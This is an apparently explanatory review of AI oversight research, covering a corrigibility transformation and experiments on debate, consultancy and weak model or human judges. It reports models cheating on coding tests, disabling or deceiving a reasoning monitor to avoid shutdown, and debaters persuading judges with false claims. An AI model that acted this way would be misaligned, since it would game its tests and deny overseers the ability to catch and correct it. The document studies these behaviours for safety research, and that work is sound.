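| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 4 | 8.1 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 7 | 7 |
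| Press the button, accept shutdown | 7 | 7.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown, even though this was the worst option under its original goal. Long-term planning still happens, but inside the predictor's estimates. Because the agent already has its reward, it loses nothing if it is shut down later and gains nothing by tampering with the reward after choosing.

Hudson proved that the new goal performs as well as the original until the first update request arrives, and that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's measure. The results depend on several assumptions:

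- The original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal.
- An action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. This would fail if, for example, people treated the agent differently because they knew it was corrigible, though Hudson expected that to work in its favour.
- Blocking an update by other means always costs the agent at least a little. If blocking were free, the agent would have no reason to avoid it.
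- Updates arrive through designated channels, so somebody has to decide who may use them. Hudson warned that the same openness could let a narrow private interest redirect the agent.

In a real system, a neural network would have to learn the estimates. The network might steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposed setting two predictors against each other in a zero-sum game, so that neither gains from influencing the choice. A trained network also might not pursue the goal it was rewarded for. Hudson argued that training on these rewards should still encourage corrigible behaviour, because accepting an update always earns more than refusing it.

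An extended version covers agents that create other agents, as each model in amplification helps to create the next. The agent can also refuse updates to its successors, so it no longer has a reason to avoid creating corrigible ones. A penalty larger than any possible gain deters it from creating incorrigible ones. The penalty requires a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggested that, for now, training a network on an incorrigible goal could serve as the list. But if corrigibility did not survive distillation, an agent could train its successor on a corrigible goal and the successor would still be incorrigible.

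Hudson first tested the transformation on agents in two simple grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable two sources of shutdown requests, only one of which was a designated channel. The transformed agents usually disabled only the undesignated source, as Hudson intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other world, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. The transformed agents behaved most like agents that had never faced updates. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well, but they often passed up ripe fruit to seek out supervised fruit.

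The third experiment used language models and no training. Three models attempted coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected that they intended to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. Some prompts also told the models that they could disable the monitor, and some described their goal in its transformed version. The table gives averages for the three models.

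| Behaviour | Told to pass the tests | Also told they could disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal nearly eliminated resistance to the monitor but did not reduce cheating. This was intended, since the method preserves the original goal, including its flaws, and leaves people to correct them. The result also shows how limited the promise about performance is, because the monitor detected almost all the cheating, and a model that left it running would rarely have submitted any code.

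The experiment is weaker evidence about training. It shows that models can follow a corrigible goal when a prompt describes one, but its three conditions did not include a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked as well. Hudson expected training on the transformed goal to instil it more robustly, but left this for future work.

Correction also depended on detection, which was done here by another language model, Qwen3.5-122B. Detection succeeded partly because current models are poor at disguising their reasoning without help. If a more capable model unintentionally misled its monitor, nobody would request a shutdown, even though the model was willing to accept one.

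## Tests of weak judges without training

Hudson's monitor caught nearly all the cheating, but a monitor weaker than the model it watches may need help, which debate could provide. Researchers can test this with little compute by using models that are already trained. A weaker model judges a debate between stronger ones, and the researchers count how often its verdict is right. Because the debaters aren't trained on the outcomes, these experiments measure how much the arguments help a weak judge. They don't show whether training the debaters through debate would make them honest.

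### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two strong models a long passage and a question about it. The models argued for opposing answers to a weaker model, which acted as judge and had not read the passage. The judge was right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, and more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later study of oversight methods, recounts that more capable consultants made the judge less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

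A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends partly on how the consultant's answer is chosen. Suppose the judge always agrees with the consultant. If the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, so is the judge. Researchers call the second arrangement open consultancy. It is closer to everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy.

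*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and on some tasks debate did not clearly help the judge. Its advantage in Khan and colleagues' setting also shrank when the judge could read the passage. Part of debate's benefit therefore comes from debaters finding and quoting the relevant lines. The 2018 digit experiment had the same limitation, since its players also saw more than the judge. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more capable. They stressed that they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method, but thought it sensible to test debate without training first.

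A judge may also know the answer before the debate starts, perhaps because the question was in its training data. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by recording each judge's belief before the debate and measuring how much the debate changes it. The title states the main conclusion.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, measures how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and four oversight games. In the debate game, played on questions about common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings did better. The debaters' results stayed flat, as expected when one debater's win is the other's loss. The paper also considers nested oversight, in which each model oversees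 a somewhat stronger one, much as in amplification. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger. The set-up assumes that both debaters argue in earnest, which a safety case would have to establish.

These debates are mostly free-form, meaning the debaters argue in ordinary prose without the claim-splitting rules that the recent theorems depend on. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

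### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem, which was either a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids. The judge also read a solution by a stronger model, the proposer. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems and the judges 13% to 65%.

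A judge that tends to agree can look better on accuracy than it is, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. For each verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), F1 combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

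*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments, adds three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 according to what it saw besides the problem.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
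| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
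| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen pair on code, debate's lead halved to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because consultancy did better with them.

On mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points with the gpt-oss pair, but the judge did just as well with only the solution as it did with the debate. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and adding the critic only offset that effect.

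A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. When half of the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles. They also calculated that differences in acceptance rate could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code.

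In the three successful pairings, most of the gain came from the judge accepting wrong solutions less often. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right solutions barely changed. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

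Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two failed pairings, the critic's advantage was slightly negative (gpt-oss) or under one point (the smaller Qwen pair). The second is that the debater must be better at checking solutions than at writing them. This was true in all five pairings, so it was not enough on its own.

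The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of the cases where their verdict was right. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate also fell. These judges mostly summarised the critic's statement.

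The published rates leave out wrong verdicts, so they do not show how carefully judges checked before reaching a verdict. In the post, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. This is hard to reconcile with their second condition. In the successful pairings, the judge's score also ended up within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge had copied the critic's verdict. If the judge is only copying, a developer could drop it and use the critic's opinion as the reward, and would have no protection if the critic had a reason to mislead.

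The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general capability, and Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges that saw the full debate. For labelling one answer at a time, a single critique is therefore a substitute that takes less compute. The result is not evidence against the theorems, because the speeches in these debates did not narrow the dispute from round to round. All the problems also had solutions that a program could check.

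### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Nobody selected the arguments that Elasky and colleagues' judges heard, whereas training favours whatever persuades the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this pressure with best-of-N sampling on coding problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean. For each question, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
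2. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judges every branch of the resulting tree. Its score is the probability it assigns to answering "yes, the solution is correct" rather than "no".
3. For each solution, the researchers work out the score that remains after a critic has chosen the most damaging of several critiques. If the critic draws only one, this is the average score over all critiques.
4. They work out which solution a proposer would submit if it chose the highest remaining score from several attempts.
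5. They check whether that solution is right.

Suppose there are two solutions and three critiques of each, with the following scores.

| Solution | Judge alone | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Average critique | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Without a critic, the proposer submits the wrong solution. Either kind of critic reverses the choice, so having the critic search for the most damaging attack makes no difference in this example.

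The real results had the same pattern. With a judge and no critic, more selection made the coding solutions worse while the judge's approval rose, which is judge hacking without any training. On the grid puzzles, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on both coding and Lean. A rebuttal round further improved coding and puzzles, but on Lean the judge approved more solutions and fewer of them were right. Giving the proposer extra thinking instead of a debate did not match these gains on coding and puzzles, but it did better than debate on Lean.

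Choosing the most damaging critiques barely improved accuracy over an unselected critic. The researchers do not treat this as settled, since noise could hide a small benefit, or the benefit might appear only under stronger pressure on the proposer. A follow-up on the same page separates the effect of averaging over many critiques from the effect of favouring the harshest ones. Averaging gave a much better estimate of how well a solution holds up, while favouring the harshest critiques did little except on coding with rebuttals.

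Having an opponent, as in the 2018 game, therefore helped, but that game's competition between optimised players had no detectable benefit. Sonnet 4.6 attacked solutions because it was instructed to, and needed no reward for winning.

One of the published transcripts is relevant to whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The program has to compute the expected number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a star with N arms, each M steps long, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), from a single example. One critique failed to find a case that broke it, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique tried two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and said the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

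Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first end and on average four more to reach the other. The critic correctly said that the formula fails but gave the wrong reason. It persuaded the judge with confident arithmetic that the judge evidently had not checked. The judge had to answer in a single word, though letting it reason first made little difference to the overall results.

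Best-of-N sampling also cannot show how training would reinforce a trick across questions, because it selects an answer to each question separately. For example, suppose that a model falsely claims to have tested a program on every edge case in one solution out of 1,000, and that this claim persuades the judge. The claim would appear in only about 1% of best-of-ten selections, so it would hardly affect the results. In reinforcement learning, each time the claim persuaded the judge, the model would become more likely to make it on later questions, until it did so routinely. Arcadia's researchers call such tricks "universal judge-hacking" and say that they cannot study them with their method.

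For the same reason, the method cannot detect the benefits hoped for in the 2018 proposal, such as a critic learning which kinds of errors to look for or a proposer learning that bluffs get exposed. It also cannot show whether two models would learn to go easy on each other or avoid strategies that training would reinforce.

Arcadia's researchers answer that success in their test is necessary but not sufficient for training to work. They cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning and best-of-N followed a similar curve relating accuracy to the judge's approval, with reinforcement learning moving further along it. They grant that the comparison is less clear with two players. Best-of-N may be too harsh a test in another respect. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* noted that a consultant which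 submits whatever the judge rates highest behaves as if it had a perfect model of the judge. Current models can only guess imperfectly what the judge will approve, which might push them towards honesty.

Cost also limits the method. The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs around $500 per question, so the main study covered only 28 questions. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics therefore reasoned in front of the judge, raised flaws that did not exist, and lost the judge's trust before they reached a real one.

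### Debate over images with perfect players

An experiment from August 2026 returned to the images of the 2018 proposal and removed a different uncertainty, how well the agents play. The judge is a small neural network that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. One agent names what the image depicts and reveals cells in support, and in a debate its opponent reveals some of the four. A program, not a neural network, computes each agent's best move, so poor play cannot explain a bad result. Irving and colleagues had compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, while the new experiment also includes consultancy.

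In one version, the judge learned from random cells and its training then stopped. As the consultant became better at choosing cells, the judge's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the set of images. Accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. With agents at full strength, it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than under consultancy, but never more than 2.9 points higher than averaging the judge's opinion over random sets of cells. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first agent away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. Averaging over random sets has the same effect, much as averaging over critiques accounted for most of the gain in Arcadia's follow-up.

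In the other version, the judge kept learning from the evidence that the agents chose to reveal, and debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see which digit the agent had named, consultancy was right 94.4% of the time and two-turn debate was right 93.3% to 94.1% of the time, depending on the scoring rule. The judge had learned to mostly trust the agent while still penalising the lies it could detect.

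This is a reason for caution about the experiments with language models, whose judges had no practice at judging debates. Debate may outperform consultancy with such a judge only because it corrects the judge's exploitable habits, without providing the deeper benefit described by the theorems. However, players in the image game cannot explain anything, so they cannot do any of the judge's reasoning for it, as debaters using language can. A few random cells also point to the right answer in most images, while a few random lines from a book usually would not.

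### A critic that may agree

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 had a more basic objection to the work of Elasky and colleagues. Because their critic could agree with the proposer, the setup sounded to this researcher more like "a scaffolded grader", a judge with an assistant, than like debate. The researcher argued that testing oversight requires an adversarial setting, because the danger is a model that argues for false claims.

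Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format, which followed a suggestion by Zachary Kenton, is not adversarial. Their reason was fairness, since a model is handicapped when it has to defend answers it would not endorse. Kenton's own 2024 experiments had let one debater choose its side but forced the other to oppose it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a different worry, that opposing positions give debaters an incentive to persuade the judge even when that leads the judge away from the truth. Arcadia's design is at the other extreme from Elasky's, with instructions that forbid the critic to concede even when the solution is right.

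The 2018 game also let the two agents state the same answer, and either could resign, so allowing agreement does not in itself depart from it. But Irving and colleagues required a payoff that makes exposing a falsehood worthwhile. The critic received no payoff in any of these language-model experiments, and its behavior came from its instructions and earlier training.

Elasky and colleagues have proposed a payoff for future training. When the proposer and critic disagree, the winner gains points and the loser loses points. When they agree, both lose points if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses if it is right. A critic that sees a right answer therefore does best to agree, since a competent judge would reject its attack and it would lose points. This is an improvement on the zero-sum game, where the critic gains by attacking everything.

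But suppose the critic finds a real flaw that is hard to explain, and has a 40% chance of convincing the judge. Attacking earns it 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. Agreeing earns it 0 if the judge would accept the answer unopposed and nobody else would discover the error, so the critic keeps quiet. Under the zero-sum rule it would speak up, because it gains from any fall in the judge's approval. The cooperative payoff also requires someone to establish that an answer is wrong when both debaters endorse it. An answer key can do this for code and mathematics, but only the weak judge can do it for the questions on which people need debate.

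The image experiment ran into a related problem. Under one rule, both agents named a class before revealing any cells, and if they named the same class, neither had a reason to reveal useful cells. The first agent still named the right digit about 94% of the time, but a judge that could not see the agents' choices identified it only 58% of the time, no better than with random cells. When the opponent had to name its class only after all the cells were visible, the judge's accuracy rose to 88%. It reached 92% when the opponent was a pure critic that never had to name a class, although the experimenters worried that free criticism could leave a judge with too little confidence in good answers.

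## Tests with human judges

Irving and colleagues wanted people to judge debates, and since 2022 several groups have tested debate that way. All used questions with known answers so they could count how often the judge was right.

### Debates about a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to a question. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Short quotations chosen by the writers made the judges more accurate, but the written arguments gave no further benefit.

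The writers didn't see each other's arguments, so they couldn't point out errors in them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same researchers added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

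Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters quoted. They also introduced consultancy as the baseline. The human debaters came from New York University's debate team, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% after human consultancy (p = 0.04). When AIs took the place of the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. The 2023 models argued badly for wrong answers, so judges often recognized when an AI consultant was lying, whereas dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time.

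The positive result is consistent with the earlier ones. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and the quotations and could already answer three questions in four, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges depended entirely on their advisers. Michael and colleagues were testing whether a second adviser helps when the first may be lying.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. For each of 121 claims about the disease, a judge gave an answer and a confidence level, questioned GPT-4o for three rounds, and then answered again. In 448 sessions the judge questioned two copies of the model arguing opposite sides, and in another 448 a single copy arguing for a randomly chosen side.

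Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 71.1% accurate after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics were 69.0% accurate after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping right answers. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

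Judges were overconfident under both methods. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Lower is better, and a judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### One debate per person

Each of Rahman and colleagues' judges heard several debates, so an earlier one could influence a later verdict. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. The basic experiment had four steps:

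1. The participant chose between two general beliefs, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to. About half of the participants in each experiment started with the false belief.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In this example, either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or it funded exploratory research and then gave up.
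3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. Neither could concede. One copy pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.
4. The participant chose again.

Participants were instructed not to look anything up. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy of the model argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and answered the participant's questions.

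| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, although the debate group had more wrong answers to correct. Debate did better because it misled far fewer of those who were already right. Similarly, most of the gain for Elasky and colleagues' model judges came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. Consultancy also made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

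Another experiment tested whether a corrected belief carries over by asking the final question about a different subtopic of the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign of transfer, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

### How strong the evidence is

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance. Of the 92 people, 19 switched to the right statement and 4 switched away from it. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. The published p-value is 0.028 because Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests they ran.

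The comparison with consultancy is weaker. A simple test on the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives a p-value of about 0.24. Comparing the gains favours debate more clearly, with an unadjusted p-value of about 0.03, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which could account for part of the difference.

Accuracy also remained low. In the debate group, 53 of 92 people ended with the right answer, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. People did much better in Khan and colleagues' experiments, with accuracy of up to 88% according to Rahman and colleagues, but those debaters could quote from a text the judge had not read. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no verified quotations, so a participant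 who had never heard of Concorde could only compare the two models' unverified claims.

Three features of the design limit how far the result generalises:

- **Topics.** The 100 pairs of statements cover only ten topics, and a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift the average. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.
- **Debaters.** The prompt told the models that winning was the primary objective, but they had no training in these debates. A trained debater might discover tricks that work on people. In his talk, Michael suggested rules that let the judge ignore debaters who argue in bad faith.
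- **Baseline.** The consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. In open consultancy, where the model picks its own side, people who simply believed Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have been right more often than those who heard the debate. Debate may therefore be useful mainly where an overseer cannot assume that the model is honest.

### Several judges instead of one

Theorists have suggested juries as a protection against systematic mistakes by a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested this partly by regrouping people from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. A weighted vote counts each person's choice in proportion to their confidence. If two people choose one statement with confidence levels of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the other with 90, the third person's choice wins.

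In other experiments, people discussed the debate with each other or with two language models before answering again. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of models, prompting some members to hold a true general belief and others a false one. The table's figures are based on group decisions for votes and for panels that had to agree, and on individual answers for the other discussions.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
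|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People discussing with each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person discussing with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven judges drawn from five different models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

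The weighted vote gave the best result for human judges, but it beat a plain majority by two groups out of 72. Discussion made people more confident but hardly changed their accuracy.

When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. With an 85% threshold, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained, so a developer would need between three and four people for each usable verdict.

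Panels of identical models showed the same conformity as cooperative debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time, though the difference was not significant. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and discussion improved the mixed panels of seven. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably help.

### Model judges on the same questions

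Carro and colleagues also used eight language models as single judges. In one version, the models had no assigned opinion. In the other, the prompt gave them the true general belief in half the cases and the false one in the rest, to imitate the split among people.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before | After debate | Assigned belief, before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
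| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 63.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

Five of the 16 changes were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Gemma did worse without a belief, and Qwen did worse with one. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, because the models' gains were inconsistent.

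People could have gained more reliably for several reasons. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. Assigning beliefs to the models removed that advantage, but the prompt told a model both to answer authentically from its belief and to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see which side was right.

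The smallest models strongly favored whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and set of beliefs and the debaters knew that person's profile. But GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues suspect that the beliefs they assigned to their models overrode the models' knowledge more strongly than those in Rahman and colleagues' study.

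### What this means for automated judging

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16.3 points, to 57.6%, and GPT-5.2's by only 5.6 points, from 84.8% to 90.4%. A developer could read the table as a reason to leave people out, since GPT-5.2 was more accurate, but the encouraging gain for people does not carry over to a pipeline in which a model judges.

The 2018 proposal allowed a model to judge if it had learned to predict human verdicts. None of these model judges had such training. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree 58% of the time, so GPT-4o matched individual people only a little more often than accuracy alone would explain.

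Filtering by confidence may not carry over to model judges either. Carro and colleagues' model judges based their confidence more on whether an answer fitted their assigned belief than on whether it was right. A pipeline that kept only confident verdicts could therefore keep mistakes caused by a judge's false beliefs.

Using human judges takes a lot of time and money. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so 10,000 verdicts would take more than 1,800 hours. In his talk, Michael said that models were not very good at judging or debating, and that debate would probably need many people and investment on the scale that companies already put into collecting human feedback.

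## Training debaters against a weak judge

The AI debaters in the human studies were not trained to win debates, although the 2018 proposal depends on such training. Since 2023 a few groups have trained language models on debate's zero-sum reward, with another model as the judge. The early runs measured whether training made the judge's verdicts more accurate, while the 2026 runs measured its effect on the accuracy of the debaters' own answers.

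### Reading comprehension, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic described the first of these runs in a 2023 progress update. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument for an assigned answer to a question about a long story. A judge that could not see the story picked the winner, and a program marked which quotations came from the text. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the raw score for the other answer. If the judge gave answer A 1.5 and answer B −0.5, A's debater gained 2 points and B's lost 2.

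Training made the debaters more convincing. Anthropic also trained the judge on the correct answers, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, so the gain probably came mostly from training the judge. The judge was also a version of Claude 2, so its only weakness was not having read the story.

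*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), from New York University, trained debaters against a fixed judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained further on human verdicts from earlier debates, much as the 2018 proposal had suggested. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a far less capable model, so this judge too was weak only because it could not read the story. At each turn, a program sampled two speeches from the debater in training, continued the debate from each one to the end, and trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

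The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate. Over training, the debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success with the training judge carried over to GPT-4o, which had no part in training (correlation 0.98). For the consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned weaknesses specific to the training judge.

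Refutation contributed little to this result. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The opponent may have helped mainly by making unsupported claims look weak by comparison.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so half of the debaters argued for a wrong answer. Training could make their arguments more useful to the judge, but it could not reward them for choosing the right answer, which the 2018 proposal requires.

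### A critic that attacks every solution

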